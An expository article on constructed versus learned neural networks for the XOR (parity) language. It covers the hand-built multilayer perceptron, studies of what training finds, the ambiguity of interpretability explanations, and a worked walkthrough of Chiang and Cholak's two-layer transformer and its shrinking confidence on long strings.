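# Constructed transformers for the XOR language, and how hand-built networks compare with learned ones

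## The XOR language, and what it means to set a network's weights by hand

The XOR language is the set of binary strings with an odd number of 1s. The string 0111 belongs to it, but 0101 and the empty string do not. The language is simple to describe, and researchers have long used it to find out what neural networks can and cannot compute. People have set the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, by hand, choosing each number so that the network recognises the language without error. Training on examples does not reliably find such weights. Anyone who wants to see how a transformer could do the task therefore has to study a hand-built network, and then ask how far its workings apply to trained networks.

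The name comes from "exclusive or", a function of two bits that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To compute the XOR of a longer string, we take the XOR of the first two bits, then the XOR of that result with the third bit, and so on. For 0111, the steps are 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, and 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. Each 0 leaves the running result unchanged and each 1 flips it, so the final result is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd.

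Much of the literature calls the language PARITY, and papers disagree about which half of the strings to accept. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, accept strings with an odd number of 1s. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, accept those with an even number, as does *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025). The choice makes no substantive difference, since reversing the sign of a network's output switches which half it accepts. However, a reader who checks formulas against the original papers has to note which convention each paper uses.

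In the XOR language, flipping any single bit of a string changes the answer, and this property matters throughout. Kövér and colleagues define the sensitivity of a function on a string as the number of single-bit flips that change the output. For XOR, the sensitivity on any string of N bits is N, the maximum. By contrast, the majority function, which tests whether a string has more 1s than 0s, keeps the same output after any one flip if the surplus of 1s is large enough. A network that misses one bit of a random string does no better than chance on XOR.

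### Flipping a state, or counting

The standard description of the language is a finite-state automaton. Such a machine has a fixed set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of current state and incoming symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string runs out. For the XOR language two states are enough. Llarena (2024), in *Automata in Space*, labels them F and T:

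| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F (start) | F | T |
| T (accepting) | T | F |

On the string 0101, the machine starts in F, stays there on the 0, moves to T on the 1, stays on the next 0, and returns to F on the last 1. F is not an accepting state, so the machine correctly rejects the string, which has two 1s.

There is another way to get the same answer. Count the 1s, divide by two, and accept if the remainder is 1. Llarena writes both procedures as short Python functions, one that folds the string together with the XOR operator and one that counts the true values and takes the remainder. They give identical outputs on every string, but they do different work on the way:

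| Part of 0101 so far | (nothing) | 0 | 01 | 010 | 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the automaton | F | F | T | T | F |
| Number of 1s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The automaton needs only one bit of memory for a string of any length, but it has to process the symbols one after another. The counter has to store a number that grows with the string, but counting does not depend on order, so a machine with access to all the symbols can count them at once. The running count also determines the state, since even counts correspond to F and odd counts to T, but a network in state T could have seen one 1, three or seventeen. Two networks could therefore agree on every string even if one tracks the count and the other tracks only the state, and we could tell them apart only by examining their internals.

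### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The oldest activation function is a threshold, or step, which outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. A threshold unit with two binary inputs, both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −0.5 computes OR, because the sum is above zero exactly when at least one input is 1. With a bias of −1.5, it computes AND. Setting weights by hand means choosing these three numbers by reasoning, without training on examples. The constructions for XOR need more numbers, and more than one layer of units, because no single threshold unit computes XOR even on two bits.

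Modern networks mostly replace the step function with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), so negative sums become 0 and positive sums pass through unchanged. The output therefore shows how far a sum is above the threshold, which a step function's output does not.

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time. At each step it computes a new hidden state, a vector of numbers, from the previous one and the current symbol, much as an automaton updates its state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others sorted the hidden states of recurrent networks into groups and modelled the network as a finite-state automaton. A feedforward network takes the whole input at once and passes it through a fixed sequence of layers, without carrying a state from one symbol to the next. The simplest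 kind is the multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers of units. With one input per bit, it can handle strings of only one length.

The transformer is a feedforward design that accepts strings of any length. Most of the constructions use encoder transformers, in which every position has access to every other. The version described below is the one Chiang and Cholak use. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), covers the many variants.

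The string first gets an extra token at the front, CLS (for "classification"). Each token then becomes a vector, the sum of an embedding that depends on the symbol and a positional encoding that depends on its position. Without the positional encoding, the network could not distinguish 01 from 10. The XOR language does not require that distinction, but Chiang and Cholak's construction still uses the positions, comparing the number of 1s against them.

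Attention comes next and is the only step at which positions exchange information. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the network takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, giving positive weights α₁, α₂, … that sum to 1. The result is Σ αⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of the values vⱼ.

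Attention averages values rather than adding them. Suppose all the scores are equal and the value is 1 at every 1 and 0 everywhere else. On 0101 with its CLS token, there are five positions, each with weight 1/5, so the average is 2/5. The output is the number of 1s divided by the length, including CLS, so a difference of one in the count changes the output less as strings get longer. Every construction for this language has to deal with that shrinking difference.

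Each layer also has a feedforward sublayer, which applies the same small network, two weight matrices with ReLU between them, to each position separately. A residual connection around both the attention and the feedforward sublayer adds the sublayer's input to its output, so that later steps can still use what earlier ones computed. After each addition, many transformers also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, though some constructions leave it out. After the last layer, the network reduces the vector at the CLS position to a number between 0 and 1 and accepts the string if that number exceeds one half.

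### Constructed, compiled and learned models

A learned model's weights start out random, and during training an optimiser changes them in many small steps, each of which lowers the error on a batch of examples. People choose the examples and the architecture, but they don't choose the mechanism the model learns.

In a constructed model, a person or an AI agent sets the weights directly. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to McCulloch and Pitts, who chose each connection in their small networks to produce logical functions. Mehta and colleagues had AI agents write transformer weights in code and did not allow any training. An agent saw its network's accuracy on 200 examples, revised the code, and repeated this dozens of times. One of the 13 algorithmic tasks was to compute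 the parity of strings of 1 to 10 bits. All 26 runs with the model Claude Opus 5.5, two per task, reached 100% accuracy on examples the agent had not seen. Only 2,046 binary strings have those lengths, and a perfect score on them is no evidence about longer strings, whereas a construction with a proof covers every length.

The agents' method makes the distinction between constructed and learned networks a little less clear, since the agents also improved their networks by trial and error. The networks still look more constructed than learned, because they follow an algorithm that fits into a short text. Mehta and colleagues had a model describe each of the best networks in at most 200 words and gave only that description to a fresh session, which rebuilt the network. On the algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network scored 100%, but so did networks that a session wrote without a description,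 so accuracy is a poor test here. Size is a better one. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, and the ones written without a description had 2,043 times as many.

A compiled model is a constructed model whose weights come from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces the weights of a standard transformer from code in RASP, a small programming language for operations a transformer can carry out. The programmer specifies operations, such as selecting certain positions or averaging a quantity, and the compiler computes the matrices.

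Constructions help establish an architecture's expressivity, meaning which functions it can compute under some setting of its weights. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) states that a model lacks the expressivity for a task when no assignment of its weights computes the right function, so one explicit assignment that does is enough to prove the model has it. Learnability concerns which functions training finds in practice. It is harder to determine, because another optimiser or data set might succeed even after a hundred training runs have failed.

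Expressivity is a prerequisite for trainability, as Strobl and colleagues note, since training cannot find weights that do not exist. Training can also fail to find weights that do exist, and Kövér and colleagues give PARITY as the canonical example. Chiang and Cholak add an intermediate question, whether a network can give the right answer with confidence rather than with a probability barely on the right side of one half. They show that a transformer can meet one of these three requirements and fail the next. *ALTA* (2024) presents another compiler for transformers and uses it both to demonstrate what transformers can express and to analyse whether training finds the same algorithms.

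### Looking inside

A probe is one of two basic tools for finding out what a network computes internally. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's hidden states. If a probe can recover the number of 1s so far, then the hidden states carry that number in a form that a simple classifier can extract. But Barez and colleagues stress that later computations may not use this information, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by working out the property itself. A common check, due to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

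In an intervention, researchers change a network's hidden state and record the effect on the output. They often take the replacement state from a run on another input. For example, a recurrent network that has processed 00 and is about to process 01 should accept, because 0001 has an odd number of 1s. If researchers first replace its hidden state with the one it has after processing 01, and that state carries the parity, the network should reject, as it would for 0101. This change in output is evidence that the network uses the parity information in its hidden state, which a probe alone cannot provide. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it, since the network may also store the same information elsewhere.

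Even a successful swap can't distinguish a network that flips a state from one that counts. Both would switch from accept to reject in this example and every other of the same form, because replacing the whole hidden state replaces the parity and the count together. To tell them apart, a researcher has to probe for the count and then alter only the part of the hidden state that carries it.

Explanations of a constructed model are less open to doubt because we know how the model works before we study it. Lindner and colleagues built their compiler partly for this reason. Explanations of a compiled model can be checked against the program that produced it, whereas explanations of learned models usually have nothing to be checked against. Llarena had a more pressing reason to use constructed models for the XOR language. Llarena wanted to compare hidden states across architectures but could get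 only recurrent networks to learn the task, and so studied a hand-built perceptron and a hand-built transformer instead of trained ones.

Even if an explanation perfectly describes the counter that a person built into a network, it may not apply to a trained network. The trained network might also count, but it might instead flip a state or use a method that nobody has thought to write down, and we couldn't tell which from its correct answers. Lindner and colleagues claim only that the weights of their own compiled models "could, in principle, be learned".

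## The XOR multilayer perceptron, built by hand and learned

A third unit can combine the OR and AND units described above to compute XOR on two bits. It subtracts the AND unit's output from the OR unit's output and checks whether the difference is above one half. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations*, presented a multilayer perceptron that extends this arrangement to strings of any chosen length N.

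Chiang and Cholak write out its weights in full. The network has N inputs, one per bit, then N hidden units and a single output unit, and every unit uses the step function H. In matrix form, with x for the input and h for the hidden layer:

h = H(W₁x + b₁)

y = H(W₂h + b₂)

The first matrix, W₁, is all ones, so every hidden unit receives the same sum k, the number of 1s in the string. The hidden units differ only in their biases, b₁ = (−0.5, −1.5, …, −N + 0.5), so hidden unit j outputs 1 exactly when k ≥ j. The first k hidden units are therefore on. The output weights alternate, W₂ = (+1, −1, +1, …), so the output unit adds up the first k terms of 1 − 1 + 1 − …. That sum is 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even, and the output bias, b₂ = −0.5, puts the threshold halfway between the two.

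Take N = 4 and the string 1011, which has three 1s:

| Hidden unit | Test | Sum plus bias | Output | Weight to output unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least one 1 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | at least two 1s | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | at least three 1s | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | at least four 1s | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The hidden layer is 1, 1, 1, 0 and the alternating sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. Adding the bias gives 0.5, which is above zero, so the network outputs 1 and accepts the string. If the remaining 0 becomes a 1, the fourth hidden unit also turns on, the alternating sum drops to 0, and the network rejects the string.

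### Width and length

The hidden layer has to widen as strings get longer. Each hidden unit receives only the count k, and its output changes at a single value of k. As k goes from 0 to N, the correct answer changes N times. With fewer than N hidden units, some pair of neighbouring counts, such as 2 and 3, would switch on the same units, and the network would give an even count and an odd count the same answer. With N hidden units, the network has (N + 1)² parameters, which is 25 for four bits and just over a million for a thousand.

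Other designs avoid this growth. *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) points out that one hidden unit is enough for any N if its activation function is a cosine, because cos(πk) is +1 for every even k and −1 for every odd k, whereas a step function or a ReLU never decreases. A deep network can also stay narrow. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) gives an exact XOR of r bits with layers at most two units wide and a depth of 2⌈log₂ r⌉, or 20 layers for a thousand bits. The network repeatedly folds the range of possible counts of ones in half. For four bits, the first fold turns a count of 3 into 1 and a count of 4 into 0, and the second turns 2 into 0. Each fold subtracts the larger counts from an even number, so odd counts stay odd, and the last fold leaves only 0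 or 1.

A harder limit is that every network of this kind has a maximum input length. The first matrix has exactly N columns, so a bit in position N + 1 has no weights. Shorter strings also work, since we can pad them with 0s without changing k. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) similarly proves that a ReLU version with N hidden units can also express parity on fewer than N bits.

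Llarena tried to train a perceptron without that limit. The network computed a vector for each symbol separately, added the vectors, and applied one more layer of weights to the total. Every attempt on XOR failed. Llarena knew of no proof that it had to fail, but there is a short one for the network in the paper's equations. That network classifies a string by whether a weighted sum of its number of 0s and number of 1s is above a threshold. Over the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, this sum can cross the threshold at most once, but the correct answer changes with each added 1. No weights could have worked, so the attempts failed because of the network's limited expressivity, not its training. Llarena then returned to the fixed-length construction, split its first sum into running totals so that it could be treated as a sequence of states, and noted that training can also find a fixed-length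 solution.

### What training finds

The network with the "at least j" units, which later authors treat as a construction, is based on learned solutions. Rumelhart and colleagues trained perceptrons on parity problems of two to eight bits by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. They drew the network as an idealised picture of the resulting solutions, and they write that they had not found this solution themselves before the training.

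The tidying matters, though. The one four-bit solution that they report in detail counts 0s:

| Number of 1s | Hidden layer, constructed | Hidden layer, learned | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1111 | 0 |
| 1 | 1000 | 1011 | 1 |
| 2 | 1100 | 1010 | 0 |
| 3 | 1110 | 0010 | 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | 0000 | 0 |

A four-bit string has an odd number of 0s exactly when it has an odd number of 1s, so either count gives the right answer. The principle is the same, but 1011 activates only one hidden unit, matching its single 0, rather than the three expected from counting 1s.

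For two bits, the match can be closer still. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, studied the smallest layered perceptron that computes XOR, with two hidden units, one output unit and nine parameters. Its units use the sigmoid function, a smooth version of the step. They list five sets of weights that solve the problem, one from backpropagation and four from a random search that kept only changes that lowered the error. Working out when each hidden unit turns on shows what three of these networks do:

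| Network | First hidden unit is on for | Second hidden unit is on for | Output weights | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | at least one 1 | two 1s | +1, −1 | −0.5 |
| Random search | at least one 1 | two 1s | +13.61, −14.04 | −6.53 |
| Backpropagation | two 0s | at least one 0 | −8.68, +8.46 | −3.94 |
| Random search | only 01 | only 10 | +8.53, +8.65 | −3.68 |

The network in the second row is the construction with larger weights and biases. Dividing its output weights and bias by 13.61 gives 1, −1.03 and −0.48. The numbers are large because a sigmoid resembles a step only when its input is far from zero. Backpropagation produced the mirror image, which counts 0s. The hidden units of the network in the last row respond to 01 and 10 separately. Those strings contain the same number of 1s, so the network cannot be counting. Although all of these networks have the same size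 and compute the same function, the construction describes two of the three learned networks well and is wrong about the other.

Larger learned networks can also mix the two approaches. In cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, an AI agent's re-run of the 1986 experiment, a four-bit network learned all 16 strings, but only two of its four hidden units cleanly tested the count. The other two were most active at intermediate counts and responded to particular combinations of bits. The re-run started the hidden biases at spread-out values, which favours the "at least j" code, but the network still learned that code only in part. Success also became rarer with length. Of five runs at each size, all solved three bits, two solved five bits, and none solved seven within 60,000 passes through the data. Rumelhart and colleagues report trying sizes up to eight, but the two experiments differ in enough details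 that the gap is hard to interpret. More width seems to help a good deal. *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* reports that gradient descent reliably learns eight-bit parity with 32 hidden units, four times the number in the construction.

### Stuck at 75%

Training can fail even on two-bit XOR. In one informal set of experiments, a perceptron with two hidden sigmoid units kept ending at 75% accuracy, although weights that solve the problem exist and the experimenter had tuned the training settings. Over 100 runs, 75% was the most common accuracy, with smaller groups at 100% and 50%.

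XOR on two bits has only four cases, so a network with 75% accuracy gets one of them wrong. In the stuck networks, both hidden units had become NOR gates, which are on only for 00, and the output unit was a NOR of the two. Together they computed OR, which differs from XOR only on 11. A single threshold unit can compute OR without a hidden layer.

The experimenter then added a third hidden unit, and the first training run reached 100% accuracy. The extra unit made the solution easier to find, but the trained network needed only two, since removing one of the three left all four answers correct. In about 70% of 20 further runs, the larger network also contained a working XOR gate with only two hidden units.

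It is less clear how often networks with two hidden units get stuck. Rumelhart and colleagues trained XOR networks hundreds of times and saw only two failures. Both networks had two hidden units and ended with the same weights, which gave correct answers on 00 and 10 and an undecided output of exactly 0.5 on 01 and 11. A higher learning rate was enough to escape this state. The experimenter who saw 75% so often suspected poor starting weights and did not rule out a bug, so the frequency in those runs is weak evidence about XOR networks in general.

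Yang and colleagues mapped how the network's error changes with its weights. They measured error as the average squared difference between the output and the correct answer, which is about 0.25 when one of the four cases is wrong and the others are right. They found broad plateaus and trenches at that level. One training path dropped into a trench and stayed there, separated from the solution by a barrier. However, their maps vary only two of the nine parameters, so there may be a way around the barrier when all nine can change.

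Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, proved that the XOR network has no local minima, contrary to the common belief at the time. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, find regions of local minima, but they count flat areas, where small changes in the weights leave the error unchanged, as local minima. These regions occur where a hidden unit is saturated, meaning that its output hardly responds to its input. They conclude that from any finite setting of the weights, some path leads steadily downhill to zero error. Training can still stall, because the slope may be too slight for an optimiser to follow in a reasonable time, or even to register in the computer's arithmetic. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers point out that more precise arithmetic reduces the number of apparent local minima.

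### How many explanations fit one trained network

The gates in the table of two-bit networks come from reading the weights, which looks straightforward in networks that small. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one such explanation passes the usual tests. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three units each on two-bit XOR, a network small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

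They first ran every circuit without the rest of the network, where a circuit is a part of the network that contains at least one path from input to output. They called a circuit perfect if it made no errors on the XOR validation data, and found 85. They then tried to read each unit in a perfect circuit as a logic gate by choosing a threshold on its activation and treating values above it as 1 and values below it as 0. A reading was valid if every gate was consistent with the gates feeding into it. The 85 circuits had 535.8 valid readings each on average, or 45,543 in total.

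They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that carry its intermediate values. They tested these units with the kind of intervention described earlier. After a swap between any two inputs, the network's output had to match the algorithm's output after the same swap. Both algorithms they tried on this network passed, fitting it in 159 different ways in total.

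Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT with at most three levels of nesting, not counting those that differ only in the order of their parts. Four of the 56 passed the intervention test perfectly in a second trained network of the same size, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 valid gate readings.

Some of these explanations are nearly the same. Two of the four surviving formulas, ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)), use the same units, but what is labelled "true" in the first is labelled "false" in the second. Other differences are harder to dismiss. In one circuit with 24 valid readings, the same unit is a NAND gate if the boundary lies at −0.003 and a NOR gate if it lies at 0.321. This is probably because its activation falls when the first 1 appears and again at the second. Such a unit carries a count with three possible values, and a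 reading that allows only 0 and 1 loses part of that count. At least some of the ambiguity therefore comes from interpreting the units as logic gates.

The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even without counting the densest circuits. No network had exactly one reading. Training to a lower error made only a modest difference, and untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

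One response Méloux and colleagues consider is that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if other explanations do the same. For anyone who wants a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but predict the same results.

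They leave open whether the problem persists in large language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that it does in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative groups of neurons that suffice for an answer are common in pre-trained models when the model is unsure and less common when it is confident.

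### Whether the designer's reading is the only one

The intended reading of the hand-built perceptron, as thresholds combined in an alternating sum, is correct, but another reading also passes the tests. In the four-bit network, the hidden units can be grouped in pairs. The first unit's output minus the second's is 1 only when the string has exactly one 1, and the third's minus the fourth's is 1 only when it has exactly three. The output unit then computes "exactly one or exactly three".

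This second reading also holds under interventions. Suppose the network is processing 1011, with the hidden layer 1110, and we replace the first pair of units with their values on 1000, which has the hidden layer 1000. The hidden layer becomes 1010. On the paired reading, "exactly one" and "exactly three" are now both true, so the output should be 1. The network's alternating sum is 2, so it does output 1. The reading and the network agree on every other swap too, because each pair adds either 0 or 1 to the sum and the output unit fires when at least one pair adds 1.

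*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, so a different choice gives a different interpretation of the same circuit. A designer chooses a level while writing down the weights, but the finished network contains only the weights. The designer still provides one interpretation that is certain to hold for all 2ᴺ inputs, so a method that rejects it must be wrong.

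The construction is also easier to read than the trained networks because its hidden units output only 0 or 1. Any boundary we draw between those values gives the same result, so no unit can be NAND under one boundary and NOR under another. A hand-built network with ReLU or sigmoid units would not have this advantage.

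## The XOR transformer of Chiang and Cholak

The perceptron needs a wider hidden layer for longer strings. A transformer has the same weights for every input length, so it cannot add units, but a longer string gives it more positions. Chiang and Cholak's construction, published in May 2022, uses these positions in place of the perceptron's hidden units. The first layer compares each position's index with the number of 1s and marks the position where the two are equal. The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even.

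Each of the two layers has two attention heads. A head is an attention computation with its own query, key and value matrices, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. The vector at each position has nine dimensions. For strings of any length, only 20 of the network's weights outside the embeddings are nonzero, and all its biases are zero.

Below, n is the length of the input including CLS, k is the number of 1s, and i is a position, from 0 at CLS to n − 1 at the last bit. The network fills in the dimensions from top to bottom:

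| Dimension | Content at position i | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the symbol is 0 | symbol embedding |
| 2 | 1 if the symbol is 1 | symbol embedding |
| 3 | 1 if the symbol is CLS | symbol embedding |
| 4 | i/n | positional encoding |
| 5 | cos(iπ) | positional encoding |
| 6 | k/n | first attention sublayer |
| 7 | 1/n | first attention sublayer |
| 8 | 1/n if i = k, otherwise 0 | first feedforward sublayer |
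| 9 | the score, at CLS only | second attention sublayer |

### The embeddings

Dimensions 1 to 3 record the symbol. No later weight uses dimension 1, so the design would work without it. Dimension 5 is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. Chiang and Cholak consider this a fairly standard choice because the original transformer also encoded positions with sine and cosine waves, though the shortest of those had a period of 2π. Dimension 5 has a period of 2.

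They concede that dimension 4 is not standard. Its value, i/n, depends on the length of the input as well as the position, so position 2 has the value 2/4 in a string of three bits and 2/101 in a string of a hundred. As *A completely uniform transformer for parity* points out, the weight matrices stay the same at every length, but the positional encoding has to be reset for each one. According to Strobl and colleagues, Yao and colleagues also used i/n when they trained transformers on languages of nested brackets, and reported strong generalisation only with that encoding.

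### Counting by averaging

In the first attention head, the query and key matrices are all zeros, so the head averages equally over all positions. The value matrix copies dimension 2 into dimension 6 and dimension 3 into dimension 7. The average of dimension 2 is k/n, and the average of dimension 3 is 1/n, because the input contains exactly one CLS token. The second head contributes nothing because its value matrix is all zeros.

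For the string 101, n is 4 and k is 2, so every position now has 2/4 in dimension 6 and 1/4 in dimension 7. The network needs the second number because its next step adds 1 to the count and subtracts 1 from it. Since the count is stored as k/n, changing it by 1 means changing the stored value by 1/n. A bias cannot supply 1/n because a bias is the same at every length.

### Marking position k

The feedforward sublayer has three ReLU units. At position i they compute

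max(0, k − i − 1)/n,  max(0, k − i)/n  and  max(0, k − i + 1)/n.

The next matrix combines them with the weights 1, −2 and 1 and writes the result to dimension 8. At positions beyond k, all three units output 0. At positions before k, their outputs are evenly spaced, so the first and third together are exactly twice the second and the result is again 0. Only at position k does something remain, because the third unit outputs 1/n and the other two output 0. For 101:

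| Position | Symbol | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Dimension 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CLS | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the marked position matters, not the symbol there. In this example, the mark falls on position 2, which holds a 0. There is always a position to mark, since k and the position numbers both range from 0 to n − 1. If the string has no 1s, the mark falls on CLS.

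### Why the perceptron's code had to change

The perceptron tests whether the count is at least j, for each j, and sums the results with alternating signs, whereas this network tests whether the count equals i. Chiang and Cholak give two reasons for the change. One is that transformers have ReLU units, not step units. That alone would be a minor obstacle, because two ReLUs can reproduce a step function on whole numbers: max(0, k − i + 1) − max(0, k − i) is 1 if i ≤ k and 0 otherwise.

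The more serious reason is that the perceptron's alternating sum relies on its +1s and −1s cancelling exactly, but the attention weights within a head must sum to 1. If n is odd, there is one more even position than odd, because the numbering starts at 0. In a head that favours the odd positions, the weight is then split among fewer of them, so each gets more.

If one head attends only to the odd positions and the other only to the even ones, then for the string 1111, with n = 5, positions 1 and 3 get a weight of 1/2 each, and positions 0, 2 and 4 get 1/3 each. With the perceptron's code, positions 1 to 4 would all contain a 1. Subtracting the second head from the first would give 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/3, where the perceptron gets 0. A string with a single 1 would give 1/2. A cutoff between 1/3 and 1/2 would still separate odd counts from even ones at this length, but it would fail at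 n = 6, where an odd count gives only 1/3. When only one position has a mark, no terms have to cancel, so unequal weights change the size of the result but not its sign.

### Testing whether k is odd

Both heads of the second layer read the mark in dimension 8 and write to dimension 9, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. Their queries read dimension 3, so they are non-zero only at CLS. Their keys read dimension 5, which distinguishes odd positions from even ones. The resulting attention scores at CLS are:

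| Head | Odd positions | Even positions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +c | −c | + dimension 8 |
| Second | −c | +c | − dimension 8 |

The constant c can be any positive number, and a larger c puts more of each head's attention on its higher-scoring positions. With c = 1 and n = 4, a head gives each higher-scoring position a weight of e/(2e + 2e⁻¹), about 0.440, and each of the others about 0.060.

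In 101, the mark of 1/4 is at position 2, which is even. The first head contributes 0.060 × 1/4 = 0.015 and the second −0.440 × 1/4 = −0.110. The score is their sum, −0.095, or exactly −tanh(1)/8. The output layer applies the sigmoid function to the score and gets 1/(1 + e^0.095) ≈ 0.476. This is below one half, so the network correctly rejects the string. Its vectors are now:

| Dimension | CLS | 1 | 0 | 1 |
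|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.095 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the middle bit becomes a 1, the mark moves to position 3. The score changes to +0.095 and the probability to 0.524, so the network accepts 111.

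A transformer cannot do this with fewer layers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that no one-layer transformer recognises the language at every length. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all strings of a given length n. For a one-layer transformer it grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, but for XOR it equals n. Intuitively, after one round of attention the vector at CLS contains averages of the input, and a feedforward sublayer of fixed size has to compute XOR from them. On long strings it fails for the same reason as a perceptron with too few hidden units.

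### Correct answers with vanishing confidence

Whenever n is even, the same calculation gives a score of

(−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c)/n².

The score is positive when k is odd and negative when k is even, as it should be, but it shrinks with the square of the length. One factor of 1/n comes from the mark, which is itself only 1/n, and the other comes from the attention weight on the marked position, which is less than 2/n. A larger c barely helps because tanh(c) never exceeds 1. With c = 1:

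| Bits in the string | n | Size of the score | Probability given to the right answer | Cross-entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.095 | 0.524 | 0.933 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.504 | 0.989 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.00015 | 0.50004 | 0.9999 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.5000004 | 0.999999 |

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the right answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1, and 1 bit when it is 1/2, as in a coin toss. On a string of 999 bits, this network assigns the right answer a probability barely above 1/2, so its cross-entropy is almost 1 bit.

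For odd n, the two heads have different softmax denominators, Z₁ and Z₂. The score is (n + 1) sinh(2c)/(nZ₁Z₂) if k is odd and −(n − 1) sinh(2c)/(nZ₁Z₂) if k is even. The signs are again right, and because both denominators grow in proportion to n, the score shrinks at the same rate. The network is slightly more confident when it accepts than when it rejects. With c = 1 it gives the string 10 a score of 0.241 and the string 11 a score of −0.121. (A reader who checks the paper's appendix will find cosh in place of sinh in one formula, and an extra factor of 2 in the last line for even n. Neither slip affects the signs.)

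Before this construction, Hahn (2020) had proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a loss of confidence is unavoidable for a broad class of transformers. By Hahn's lemma, changing one input symbol other than the one at the output position changes the output vector by O(1/n), or at most C/n, where n is the input length and C is a constant that depends on the weights but not on n.

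The proof follows the change through the layers. At the start, only the vector at the altered position differs. Because the weights and embeddings are bounded, the attention scores have an upper bound that does not depend on n. No single position can then receive more than a constant times 1/n of the attention, so the altered position changes the vector at every other position by at most a constant times 1/n. In the next layer, each position averages many vectors that have changed by about 1/n and one that has changed by more but has a weight of about 1/n, so the average again changes by about 1/n. The feedforward sublayers can enlarge a difference only by a constant factor. Since the number of layers is fixed, these factors multiply into another constant.

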